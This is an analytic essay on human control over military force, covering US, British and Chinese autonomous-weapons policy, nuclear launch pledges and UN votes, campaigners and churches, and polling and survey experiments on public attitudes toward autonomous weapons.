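Anything else, including our munition, goes through two reviews. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff review the design and test plans. They must be satisfied that commanders will be able to exercise appropriate judgment and that the weapon will stay within the intended time and area. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research, and the reviewers check whether the weapon worked in realistic tests, whether its controls make sense to a trained operator,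 and whether the training and procedures exist.

What "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires therefore depends on the weapon. The Congressional Research Service, which advises American lawmakers, explains that the phrase means broad human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, not manual control of it. For the munition, this could be the commander's decision to search that square for that half hour and the officials' earlier decisions about its design.

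The directive doesn't ban any type of autonomous weapon. A sentry gun that selects and shoots people without an operator's approval would need both reviews but could pass them, whereas the Red Cross would prohibit it. The directive doesn't cover cyber weapons. Because it is about weapons, it also doesn't require the senior review for a program that only recommends targets for a piloted aircraft to bomb, however many targets the program recommends.

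This is still more than most countries have published. The directive names the officials who must approve a weapon and lists what they must check, so it does better than the declarations on the second test. It is weak on the third because the department can rewrite it.

### Pressure to move faster

On 8 June 2026 President Trump directed the US armed forces and national security agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). The next month Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argued for updating the definitions rather than overhauling them. These definitions determine which weapons go to senior reviewers. If officials widened the category of semi-autonomous weapons, more weapons would no longer need senior review, even if the wording on human judgment stayed the same.

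On 30 September the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. According to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), the Pentagon intends to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and have the command partly working by 1 October. The officials in charge describe its mission as leading the department "in autonomous warfare" and rapidly building cheap unmanned systems in large numbers.

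A new command doesn't repeal the directive, and many drones are not autonomous weapons, since a pilot on the ground flies them and chooses what they hit. The workload is more likely to be the difficulty. Two rounds of review by three of the Pentagon's most senior officials are manageable for a missile that takes ten years to develop, but much harder to manage for dozens of cheap drones whose makers change the targeting software every few weeks. The Pentagon could hire more staff to prepare the reviews or review whole families of drones at once. It could also waive the reviews for urgent military need more often, but waivers would then start to become the normal procedure.

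### The Senate committee's draft

Two days after Trump's order, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the annual defence authorisation act that would put the directive's central phrase into law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the department would have to ensure that personnel exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" and that commanders and operators can exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". The committee also urges the department to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and military AI.

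These aims conflict only if human judgment means that a person must approve each target, rather than approve the design and set the limits of an attack. Senior Democrats wrote most of the language, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it into the draft, so this looser idea of human judgment has support in both parties.

The draft sets more specific requirements for the weapons themselves than the directive does. Operators would have to be able to supervise the weapons and to intervene or end an attack. The weapons would need a fail-safe way to switch to manual control, and they would have to send operators adequate monitoring data and record how they selected targets.

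The directive leaves it unclear whether anyone must be able to call off a strike while the munition is in flight. Under the committee's draft, a munition that stopped communicating after launch would have trouble complying because nobody could supervise it, so its makers would probably have to add a data link. But enemies jam data links, which is one of the main reasons armies want weapons that can finish an attack on their own. Pentagon lawyers might argue that a munition with a link "allows" supervision even when the link is down.

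The requirement to record how a weapon selected its targets is similar to the traceability requirement that the UN expert group cut in September, when the United States and other governments insisted on changes to the group's report.

The committee also wanted a database of failures and near misses, and independent testing against enemies who adapt. The office that would do the testing faced a two-thirds cut in its proposed budget, so the testing requirement could be hard to meet. Another provision would bar using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

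A committee draft is not binding until both houses of Congress pass the same text and the president signs it. The draft also recommended a command for robotics and autonomous systems. In a memo of 30 November, Pentagon officials said they still planned to consult Congress about the command's powers by the end of the year. If Congress passed no legislation, they wrote, the defence secretary could "delegate available authorities as necessary".

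Putting the phrase into statute would mainly make it harder for a later defence secretary to drop. At present the secretary could do that by reissuing the directive, but changing a statute would require Congress to agree. The word "appropriate" would still leave the Pentagon a great deal of room to decide what the law required.

### British and Chinese policy

Britain's policy is close to the American one in substance. The Ministry of Defence said in 2022 that weapons which identify, select and attack targets must have "context-appropriate human involvement", which could mean real-time supervision or control through limits that people set beforehand. A munition could meet the requirement through preset limits, without anyone supervising it in flight.

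A House of Lords committee urged the British government in December 2023 to adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons, but ministers declined. Britain still argued against adding "identify" to the definition discussed in the 2025 UN talks. According to Bruun and colleagues, it said that selecting a target already includes identifying it, and that the extra word could make the definition too narrow. The experts added the word anyway the following year.

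Britain has supported the Political Declaration and all three summit texts while resisting binding rules in Geneva. These positions are consistent if the government sees human involvement as good military practice that it wants to be free to adjust, but they are harder to reconcile if it sees human decision-making as a duty Britain owes to other countries.

China has signed fewer of the declarations but has used stronger language in some of its own papers. In 2022 it proposed dividing autonomous weapons into unacceptable and acceptable types. Acceptable weapons would always be under human control, and people could suspend them at any time. This is stricter than the American directive on one point, because the munition in our example would need a working abort command for the whole half hour.

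The unacceptable category is as narrow as the ban China proposed in 2018, so a munition with a fixed target profile and no abort command fits neither category. China doesn't explain in its paper what should happen to such a munition.

China has also tried to keep the UN talks narrow. Bruun and colleagues list China, Israel, Russia and the United States among the few states that insisted on keeping the word "lethal" in the definition. Most other states wanted to remove it, partly because the rules might otherwise not cover weapons that only injure people or destroy property.

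At The Hague in 2023, China recommended handling military AI through the UN, which may help explain why it signed that summit's text but none of the later ones. China's armed forces have published no counterpart to Directive 3000.09. Outsiders can therefore read what Chinese diplomats say about human control, but can't find out which officer would have to approve a Chinese version of the munition or what that officer would have to check.

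## Human control of nuclear launch decisions

China publishes little about who would approve an autonomous weapon, but on 16 November 2024 President Xi Jinping and US President Joe Biden affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Most other nuclear powers have made similar promises. The nuclear powers probably come closer to consensus on this than on human control of any other decision.

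The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* lists statements by seven of the nine nuclear-armed states and describes "a broad but loose consensus".

| Who | When | What they promised or affirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | June 2022 | "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times" |
| United States, Britain and France | 29 July 2022 | "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use |
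| United States and China | 16 November 2024 | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" |
| Pakistan | After December 2024 | Support for "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions" |
| China | November 2025 | "all relevant weapons systems are under human control" |
| India | February 2026 | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" |
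| United States | May 2026 | A human "in the loop", in all cases, for informing and executing the president's decisions |
| Russia | 2026 | Human involvement and judgment "play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" |

The Biden administration promised in its October 2022 nuclear strategy to keep humans in control of nuclear launch decisions. The Trump administration repeated the promise in 2026, although by then it opposed UN resolutions on military AI that the Biden administration had supported.

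The promises differ more than they appear to. Pakistan uses the phrase "meaningful human control", which Russia opposes in international agreements because the phrase has no clear legal definition. Russia's own wording is among the loosest, because human judgment could play a decisive role in the field as a whole without a person making every important decision.

North Korea and Israel, which has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, are not on the list. A North Korean law of September 2022 provides for an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an attack endangers the country's nuclear command system. "Automatic" may only mean that officers would carry out orders given in advance, so the law doesn't prove that North Korea would let a machine launch nuclear weapons, but it is hard to reconcile with a promise that a person will decide at the time.

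### What happens before the decision

The sentence that Biden and Xi agreed on covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), a working paper by France, the United Kingdom and the United States, also includes actions "critical to informing" that decision, so people must take part in producing the information that a leader relies on, as well as in carrying out the order.

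An American president warned of incoming missiles might have about ten minutes to respond. By then, software could have identified the missiles' heat in satellite data, classified the attack as real, estimated how many American missiles would survive it and ranked the possible responses. If the president chose the top-ranked response, a human would have made the decision, as Biden and Xi wanted, but a different estimate from the software might have led the same president to wait.

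The three-power text would require a human to be involved in each critical step. It doesn't define "critical" or "involvement", so an officer who read the software's estimate aloud over the telephone might meet this requirement. Automation bias would make that officer less likely to question the estimate.

In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile, then four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles. He was right, and investigators later blamed sunlight reflecting off clouds. Petrov had no authority to launch missiles. If he had passed the warning on as genuine, Soviet leaders would still have made the decision, but with much worse information.

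A calculation shows why a person in his position matters. A warning system might never miss an attack and raise a false alarm on only one day in 10,000. If the chance of an attack on any given day is one in a million, the system will still produce about 100 false alarms for every real one. An alarm then has only about a 1% chance of being real, even though the system is right on 99.99% of days. In a severe crisis, when the daily chance of an attack might be one in a thousand, the same alarm would be about 91% likely to be real. How much to trust the alarm therefore depends on a political judgment about what the other side is likely to do.

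Armed forces may still have reason to use AI in early warning. If better software cut false alarms by 90%, the chance that a peacetime alarm was real would rise from about 1% to about 9%, and leaders would face far fewer alarms. Earlier detection could also give them more time. But leaders might trust the better system too much, or an enemy might corrupt its data. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports warnings from experts, including former military officials, that such "poisoning" could lead to hasty or misguided launches.

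The three powers also promised to maintain a deliberate process that gives leaders enough time to gather information and consider their options. This promise may protect a leader's judgment better than the one about human control, since a person with two minutes to decide can do little except accept the software's recommendation. But the paper doesn't specify how much time is enough, and a government can't extend the time before incoming missiles arrive.

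### The nuclear clause in the declarations

The United States included the wording from the 2022 paper in the first version of its Political Declaration on military AI, in February 2023, but removed it from the final text that November. It may have dropped the clause because most of the governments it hoped to attract had no nuclear weapons.

The clause had a similar history at the REAIM summits, appearing in the Seoul text of 2024 but not in the Hague text of 2023 or the A Coruña text of 2026. The Seoul text, which the United States, Britain, France and Pakistan endorsed, described human control and involvement in nuclear decisions as "especially crucial".

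Dropping the clause left national commitments in place. But 61 states, including many without nuclear weapons, had supported the Seoul text, and no later summit text has renewed that support. China didn't endorse the Seoul text, though it agreed with Biden on the narrower sentence two months later. It was apparently more willing to make a statement with the United States alone than to join one drafted at a summit.

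### The General Assembly's resolution

Mexico took the subject to the UN in 2025. On 1 December, the General Assembly adopted *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), in which it demanded that humans keep control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems until nuclear weapons are eliminated. It also urged nuclear-weapon states to publish policies affirming that these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use.

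The nuclear resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025). At the same session, 164 states voted for the resolution on autonomous weapons, 46 more than voted for the nuclear one, although the main military powers agree much more about nuclear launches than about autonomous weapons.

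In the earlier committee vote of 115 to 8, six of the eight opponents had nuclear weapons: France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, Britain and the United States (Bjertén and Varella, 2025, *A New World Order Requires Bold Action*). The other two were Argentina and Burundi. According to RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, every nuclear-weapon state either opposed the final resolution or abstained.

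Three of the governments that had promised to keep nuclear launch decisions under human control voted against the resolution. This looks odd, because its preamble quotes the Biden–Xi sentence and part of the 2022 pledge with approval and urges other states to make similar declarations.

France, the United Kingdom and the United States gave their reason in a joint *Explanation of vote* (2025), saying that the resolution did not "sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI. They then repeated their commitment to human control almost word for word.

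The complaint has some merit. The resolution mentions AI's benefits only for disarmament, such as checking that states have given up their weapons, and doesn't address whether better warning software could prevent a mistaken launch. But other governments shared the concern without voting against the text. According to an unofficial transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), Switzerland said the text could have better shown how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war, but voted for it anyway. Japan abstained because it wanted more balance between risks and opportunities.

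The three opposing governments may also have disliked how much the resolution covers. None gave this as a reason, but their defence ministries' lawyers would probably have noticed it. The 2022 promise applies only to actions "critical" to a decision, and each government can decide which those are. The resolution demands control and oversight of entire command and communications systems, which could include software that routes messages or schedules maintenance.

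States voted separately on two paragraphs, one about AI's technical flaws and one that put the subject on the Assembly's agenda for 2026, but not on the demand for human control. The lack of a vote is only weak evidence that opponents accepted that demand, because governments that meant to reject the whole text had little need to single it out. It is consistent, though, with the three Western powers saying that they accept the principle but not this resolution.

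Egypt's delegate regretted that Mexico had made the text much less ambitious to win over the nuclear powers, which "still elected to turn their back". The final version only calls for them to report voluntarily on their policies, "without prejudice to national security", and General Assembly resolutions don't bind them. Since they rejected even this limited request, they are unlikely to accept inspections.

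### Two treaties and their conferences

The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. Three of them addressed human control in their national reports for the treaty's 2026 review conference. The American and Russian reports contained the promises in the table, while France's report referred to the 2022 commitment. These were statements of national policy and did not bind other states.

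In 2021 an American commission on AI recommended that key states affirm that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons". It also recommended that the United States discuss with Russia and China how AI affects stability in a crisis. Most of those key states have since made the affirmation in some form. But in July 2026 the Arms Control Association found that the nuclear powers had not agreed on definitions or limits for AI in nuclear operations, and that the major ones were not discussing how to implement or enforce the principle.

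States that reject nuclear weapons altogether have gone a little further. WGAU's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026) reports that on 4 December 2026 the 75 parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control. They warned about AI in early warning and in command, control and communications, so their concern included the steps before a launch as well as the launch itself. The declaration had wide support among the states attending, but all nine nuclear-armed states, to which it was addressed, boycotted the conference.

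### American law

The United States has written a version of the principle into law. In its defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, Congress made it national policy that using AI should not weaken the requirement for "positive human actions in execution of" a president's decisions on nuclear use.

The statute covers less than the executive's own promise. "Execution" means carrying out the order, for example when a launch crew authenticates a message and turns its keys. The statute doesn't mention the information that led the president to give the order. It also states a policy about what AI "should not" do, which is weaker than a prohibition.

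The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of June 2026 would add a categorical ban on using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to the Arms Control Association. Members of both parties sought such a ban in 2023.

The committee finished its draft without a ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill eight days earlier. Nuclear targeting means deciding which silos, bases or command posts each warhead should hit. Planners do much of this long in advance, but some targets move. Software might search satellite images for mobile missile launchers, estimate where they will be in twenty minutes and reassign warheads to match. The committee's clause would allow all of this as long as the software didn't decide to launch.

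A president who approved such a strike would be deciding whether to use nuclear weapons, but might have little idea why the plan included a launcher parked beside a town. The three-power promise should cover this case, because choosing the targets is critical to executing the decision. The American statute and the Senate clause don't clearly cover it, though both would be harder for a president to abandon than the promise.

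### Whether anyone could check

None of these promises includes a means of verification. The 2022 paper by France, the United Kingdom and the United States calls for arms control treaties that are "reciprocal and verifiable" but does not set that condition in its clause on human control.

Verifying human control would be much harder than counting missiles, which American and Russian inspectors did for years. An inspector who visited a command centre might see an officer at every desk without learning how often those officers overruled the software. The host country could change the software the next day. It would also have a good reason to refuse the visit, because anyone who knew exactly how its warning system worked would have a better chance of deceiving the system.

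Governments could compare how long their procedures give leaders to decide without opening their systems to each other. They could also require a second type of sensor to confirm an attack before software may classify it as real, and describe those rules to one another. A rival would still have to take much of this on trust.

The lack of verification might matter less because governments usually have strong reasons of their own to keep humans in control of nuclear launches. No leader wants a program to start a nuclear war, and few would willingly give up personal control of their country's most powerful weapons. This self-interest makes their promises of human control more believable, but it also makes the promises weaker evidence that governments regard preserving human agency as a duty, since keeping them normally requires little sacrifice.

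Keeping humans in control is riskier for a government that fears an enemy could kill its leaders before they gave an order. The Soviet Union had this fear, and in the 1980s it built a system called Perimeter in response. If sensors detected nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and contact with the leadership was lost, the authority to retaliate would pass to a small crew in a deep bunker. Soviet designers had considered a fully automatic version, which would not have depended on a crew that might hesitate or die, but the government kept the crew. It accepted some risk that retaliation would fail so that it could leave the final decision to people, more than thirty years before any of the promises in the table. It may have done so only because it feared an accident.

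## Campaigners, scientists, churches and public opinion

Article 36, a small British campaign group, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate on autonomous weapons in 2013, the year it helped launch the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Pakistan now applies the phrase to nuclear weapons. Such groups can't bind governments, but they have supplied much of the language that governments argue over. They also say the public supports them.

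### What the campaigners and the Red Cross want

The campaign at first demanded a total ban on developing, producing and using fully autonomous weapons, according to a 2019 statement by Amnesty International UK, one of its members. Under such a ban, no army could have the munition in the earlier example, even to attack tanks in an empty desert.

By 2022 support was growing for a two-tier treaty that would ban some autonomous weapons and limit the rest, according to a workshop report from the Red Cross and Red Crescent Conference (2022). Human Rights Watch, which co-founded the Stop Killer Robots campaign, changed its wording in the same direction. Human Rights Watch (2021) wanted negotiations "to ban killer robots", whereas its *Resounding Support for a ‘Killer Robots’ Treaty* (2024) asked for a treaty to "ban and regulate" them. The campaign's website now describes its policy as new law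 "to ensure human control over force", but the campaign's petition still calls for a treaty banning killer robots, so someone who signs it may want a stricter treaty than the campaign does.

The Red Cross set out its own version of the two tiers in May 2021. It wanted to ban autonomous weapons that target people, and those whose effects their users can't adequately understand and predict. For other autonomous weapons, it wanted limits on the targets, area, duration and scale of an attack. It also wanted to restrict where armies use them, for example to places without civilians. Finally, it wanted to require enough supervision for someone to step in and switch the weapon off in time, so our munition would need a working abort command.

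In October 2023 the Red Cross's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, jointly asked world leaders to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons and "to conclude such negotiations by 2026" (quoted in NE Herald's *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems*). In August 2026, with negotiations not yet begun, they renewed the appeal and warned that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line" (Al-Monitor, 2026), by which they meant machines targeting humans on their own. The appeal did not call for a blanket ban, according to ICTJ's *UN and Red Cross Step Up Call for International Rules* (2026).

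The November conference also failed to start negotiations, and ICRC (2026) repeated its call for binding rules in response. Four days later Spoljaric made the same case to the UN Security Council, where the United States and Russia are both permanent members. Her speech, ICRC's *No weapon, technology or method of war* (2026), takes its title from the start of a sentence that ends with "beyond the limits of human control".

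The Future of Life Institute, an American think tank founded in 2014 to reduce large-scale risks from technology, also wants a binding treaty. In September 2026 it sponsored a forum in New York with the Red Cross, the UN's human-rights office and six governments. The institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026) warns that military AI could accelerate terrorism and enable genocide. Human control would not remove this danger, because a militia leader could personally approve every target for a thousand cheap drones and still carry out a massacre.

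These groups want a treaty but do not always agree on where to negotiate it. ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* quotes the August appeal's statement that the CCW conference "offers the clearest path available". Human Rights Watch (2019) pointed instead to the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions, which willing governments negotiated outside the CCW after talks there failed. Løvold reported that, for 2026, Stop Killer Robots wanted the CCW to set a one-year deadline for negotiations. Russia could not veto a treaty negotiated outside the CCW, but Russia and the United States would probably not join it.

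### What the scientists signed

AI researchers have issued three well-known statements on autonomous weapons. In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". More than 4,000 AI and robotics researchers eventually signed, along with over 20,000 other people, including the physicist Stephen Hawking and the businessman Elon Musk. The letter predicted that such weapons would become cheap enough for terrorists and dictators to use. Because the proposed ban covered only offensive weapons, it would have allowed systems that shoot down incoming missiles.

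In August 2017 the founders of 116 robotics and AI companies in 26 countries wrote to the parties to the CCW. Musk signed again, as did Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. The letter asked governments to "find a way to protect us all from these dangers". It didn't use the word "ban", although newspapers widely reported it as a call for one. A government that preferred voluntary guidelines could therefore say it was doing what the letter asked.

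Both letters asked governments to act. In a July 2018 pledge, also organised by the Future of Life Institute, signers agreed that "the decision to take a human life should never be delegated to a machine" and themselves promised not to take part in or support the development, manufacture, trade or use of lethal autonomous weapons. About 160 organisations, including Google DeepMind, and some 2,400 individuals signed at the launch.

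The pledge is among the clearest statements of human agency from any group, and it is stricter than anything the major military powers have accepted. But nobody checks whether signers keep their promise, and much AI research has several uses. An engineer who signed couldn't help build our munition, but if she published a better method for recognising vehicles in poor light, an arms company could use it in the munition without asking her. The pledge also depends on signers turning down work, which is easier for a university professor than for a company whose largest customer is a defence ministry.

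### The churches

As early as 2014, more than 160 religious leaders and organisations signed an interfaith declaration in favour of a ban. The Catholic Church has since become the most prominent religious voice. Unlike other churches, it takes part in the talks as governments do, because the Holy See is a party to the CCW.

The Vatican's first major initiative on AI, the Rome Call for AI Ethics, was less demanding. The Pontifical Academy for Life, Microsoft, IBM, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and an Italian minister signed it in February 2020. Jewish and Muslim leaders joined in 2023, and leaders of several Asian religions joined in Hiroshima in 2024. Its six principles are transparency, inclusion, responsibility, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy. None of them requires a person to make any particular decision. The support of so many religions and two large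 technology companies is impressive, but they committed to only about as much as governments did under the OECD's principles.

Pope Francis was much firmer when he addressed G7 leaders in June 2024. He asked them to reconsider lethal autonomous weapons and ultimately ban them, and said, "No machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being." His successor, Leo XIV, devoted his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026), to protecting the human person in the age of AI. An encyclical, a formal letter of Catholic teaching, carries great authority within a church of about 1.4 billion people but has no legal force for states.

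On 30 October 2026 Leo told a group of AI scientists that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight, according to Catholic World News' *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*. This covers prisons and courts as well as weapons, which is nearly the full range of the strong claim. But "oversight" is looser than Francis's sentence, because a weapon that chose whom to kill while an operator watched would still be under human oversight.

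Leo also said that many of the ethical principles for AI are already known, and that the world needs institutions, especially international ones, to put them into practice. The November conference failed three weeks later, which tends to support his view.

### Scholars who reject a ban

Some scholars think a ban would be a mistake. In 2010 the roboticist Ronald Arkin argued that machines might one day behave better in war than soldiers do. A frightened soldier at a checkpoint may shoot at a car that doesn't slow down, because waiting to find out who is inside could get him killed. A robot has no life to protect, so it could wait. It would also feel no anger after losing a comrade. Arkin has supported a moratorium until machines can meet such a standard, but a permanent ban would exclude even machines that met it.

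The law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman argued in 2013 that a ban on autonomous weapons wouldn't work. They said that armies add autonomy in small steps, for example by letting a missile-defence system run with less and less supervision, so it is hard to say at what point a ban would apply. They also argued that the governments with the most to gain from these weapons would be the least likely to comply. They wanted governments to develop common standards gradually under existing law, which is close to what the United States now proposes in Geneva.

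Campaigners reply that bans have worked before. Governments prohibited blinding laser weapons in 1995, before any army had used them widely. The landmine treaty led most countries to destroy their stocks, but Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland left it between December 2025 and February 2026 because they feared Russia. A treaty on autonomous weapons would face the same pressure.

Human Rights Watch answered the argument about emotions in 2012 by pointing out that soldiers' emotions include compassion, which restrains them. Troops sometimes refuse to fire on protesters in their own country, and a dictator with obedient machines would not face that risk.

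Scholars also disagree about responsibility and dignity. *Algorithmic Aversion?*, by Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka, quotes Marcus Schulzke, who argues that armies already share responsibility among the people who give orders, set rules and carry them out. Programmers and commanders could answer for a machine in the same way if they failed to do what was needed to prevent harm. Campaigners reply that this still leaves the gap in criminal liability that they want a treaty to close.

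The political scientist Frank Sauer objects on grounds of dignity that a machine "has no conception of what its action means" when it kills someone. Critics answer that the victim may not care, and that human soldiers often fall far short of the standard this argument sets for machines. I find the second reply stronger. People do care how others treat them as well as what happens to them, but a bombardment by human gunners who never see their victims is hardly more respectful than a strike by our munition.

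A two-tier treaty could still allow a munition that attacks only tanks, so the dispute with Arkin is now mainly about machines like the robot at the checkpoint. The Red Cross would ban such machines however well they performed.

### What the polls asked

Polls matter in this debate for legal as well as political reasons. Under the Martens Clause, part of the laws of war since 1899, people remain protected by "the dictates of public conscience" even where no treaty covers their case. Campaigners cite public opposition as evidence that autonomous weapons violate those dictates, though lawyers disagree about how much legal force the clause has.

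The most widely quoted poll is Ipsos' *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2021), which surveyed 20,505 adults online in 28 countries. Ipsos told them that the UN was reviewing the "strategic, legal and moral implications" of weapons that, unlike today's drones, select and attack targets without human intervention, then asked how they felt about the use of such weapons in war. On average, 61% were opposed, 21% were in favour and 17% had no opinion. Opponents outnumbered supporters in every country except India, where 56% were in favour.

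Among opponents, 66% said that machines should not be allowed to kill, 53% worried that nobody would be accountable and 42% feared technical failures (respondents could evidently give more than one reason). The objection to machines killing is one of principle, whereas better engineering might remove the fear of technical failures.

Stop Killer Robots stressed that majorities opposed such weapons even in Russia (58%), Britain (56%), the United States (55%), China (53%) and Israel (53%), whose armies are developing them. The Chinese and Israeli majorities are within the poll's margin of error. The samples in China, Russia, Israel, India and six other countries were more urban, educated or affluent than the population. In late 2018, Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries* had found 60% opposed in China and 41% in Israel, so opinion in some countries had changed a good deal,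 though the overall average was the same.

The campaign paid for the 28-country poll, but this probably didn't distort the answers much. In 2013 the political scientist Charli Carpenter surveyed 1,000 Americans through the University of Massachusetts and found about 55% opposed, the same figure Ipsos found in the United States over seven years later. She also tested the campaign's vocabulary and found no significant difference between asking about stopping "killer robots" and asking about banning "fully autonomous weapons", according to *Survey shows widespread public opposition to 'killer robots'* (2013).

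A sponsor influences the results more through its choice of what to ask. In 2019 Stop Killer Robots published a poll of ten European countries that asked whether the respondent's country should "work towards an international ban", and 73% said yes. Eight of those countries were also in the later Ipsos poll, and the table compares six of them.

| Country | Opposed to use in war, 2020–21 | In favour of working towards a ban, 2019 |
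|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 59% | 80% |
| Italy | 59% | 75% |
| Switzerland | 60% | 72% |
| Spain | 66% | 77% |
| Belgium | 66% | 71% |
| Hungary | 70% | 78% |

In these six countries, support was between 5 and 21 points higher on the question about a ban. Different samples and dates may explain some of the gap, but people who are unsure about a weapon can also easily agree that their government should work towards an international ban. In the Netherlands, which had the largest gap, 26% had told Ipsos they were unsure.

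The research company Dynata's October 2026 poll for the Future of Life Institute, covering Britain, France and Germany, produced an even higher figure. Løvold reports that 94% of British respondents supported an international treaty "to control the use of AI weapons", with similar results in the other two countries. Almost anyone could support a treaty described so broadly, including a British general who wanted thousands of autonomous drones but also wanted to control how Russia used its own. The poll is good evidence that Britons want some rules, but we can learn little from it about whether they think a person must approve each attack.

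*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a survey on specific military uses of AI, with no advocacy group as sponsor. Ipsos surveyed 1,000 people for the study in each of nine countries, including China, the United States, Britain, France and Germany, in January 2026. Respondents rated six uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). The least popular use in every country was a "defense system" that finds and destroys enemy units "without human intervention".

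Even so, Britain was the only country where the average rating for that system, 3.89, was below the midpoint of 4. The question described a defensive weapon used against enemy units on a battlefield and did not mention moral implications or civilians. So British support for restricting these weapons can look nearly unanimous, like a modest majority or like an almost even split, depending on the question.

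Respondents were more comfortable with AI that identifies targets for air strikes or suggests ways to attack. These uses leave the final decision to a person, at least formally. The public therefore seems to start objecting roughly when no person has to approve the decision. The survey didn't cover how much attention the approver should pay.

Jungherr and colleagues also found that only about 5% of the variation in support for military AI was between countries, and the rest was among people in the same country. Publics in these nine countries resemble each other much more than one would expect from their governments' votes at the UN, partly because opinion within each country is divided.

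### When human control has a price

In an ordinary poll, people can support human control without having to accept any disadvantage. Survey experiments come closer to the last of the four tests, because researchers tell some respondents that a human decision would lead to more deaths or give an enemy an advantage.

In June 2022, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka gave 999 Americans a story about a UN-backed operation against insurgents in Nigeria. In the story, a commander could attack a suspected training camp with either a drone whose human pilot chose the target or one whose software did. The researchers told some groups how often each type of drone had mistaken civilians for insurgents.

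Without information about how often each drone made mistakes, only 7% of respondents preferred the autonomous one. Learning that both made mistakes equally often doubled their odds of choosing it, which implies a share of about 13%. Learning that the piloted drone was modestly worse raised the odds another tenfold, to a share of roughly 60%. A much larger advantage for the autonomous drone made little further difference.

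Many people apparently oppose autonomous weapons because they expect the weapons to hit the wrong people. A separate group of 300 Americans estimated the risk of misidentification at about 55% for the autonomous drone and 37% for the piloted one. But more than a third of respondents seem to have chosen the human pilot even when told this would endanger more civilians. Some may not have believed the numbers, and others may have objected on principle. In the group that heard nothing about error rates, one person wrote that killing "needs to be done by human hands".

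The arguments about accountability and dignity had less effect. Telling respondents that officers would answer for unlawful deaths did not make them more willing to use the autonomous drone. In another survey, 71% saw no difference in dignity between the two ways of being killed, although 41% thought killing by software was less ethical.

An earlier paper, *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (Horowitz, 2016), tested two other influences on Americans' views of autonomous weapons. Respondents were much more willing to use the weapons when this would protect American troops, and more supportive of developing them when other countries or armed groups were doing so. Horowitz, a political scientist who later led the Pentagon office that updated Directive 3000.09, concluded that it was too early to say that the weapons violated the public conscience.

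Carpenter (2016), in *How not to measure the public conscience*, objected that the experiment led people to think only about military usefulness. The experiment mentioned no unwanted side effects or moral concerns, so it measured when people would set their principles aside rather than what those principles were. Horowitz (2016), in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, replied that simple polls are also flawed because they mix people's views on autonomy with their views on weapons in general. For example, a pacifist who tells Ipsos that she opposes autonomous weapons may oppose piloted bombers just as much.

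Both criticisms are fair, but Carpenter's applies less to the Nigerian scenario, which reminded every respondent that civilians might die. In that scenario, most people gave up human control for a moral reason, to save civilians.

The effect also appears outside the United States. *Mind over Metal*, by Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, repeated the idea in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* reports that information about the risk of mistakes moved opinion similarly in all four countries. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. Chinese respondents were more supportive of autonomous weapons overall.

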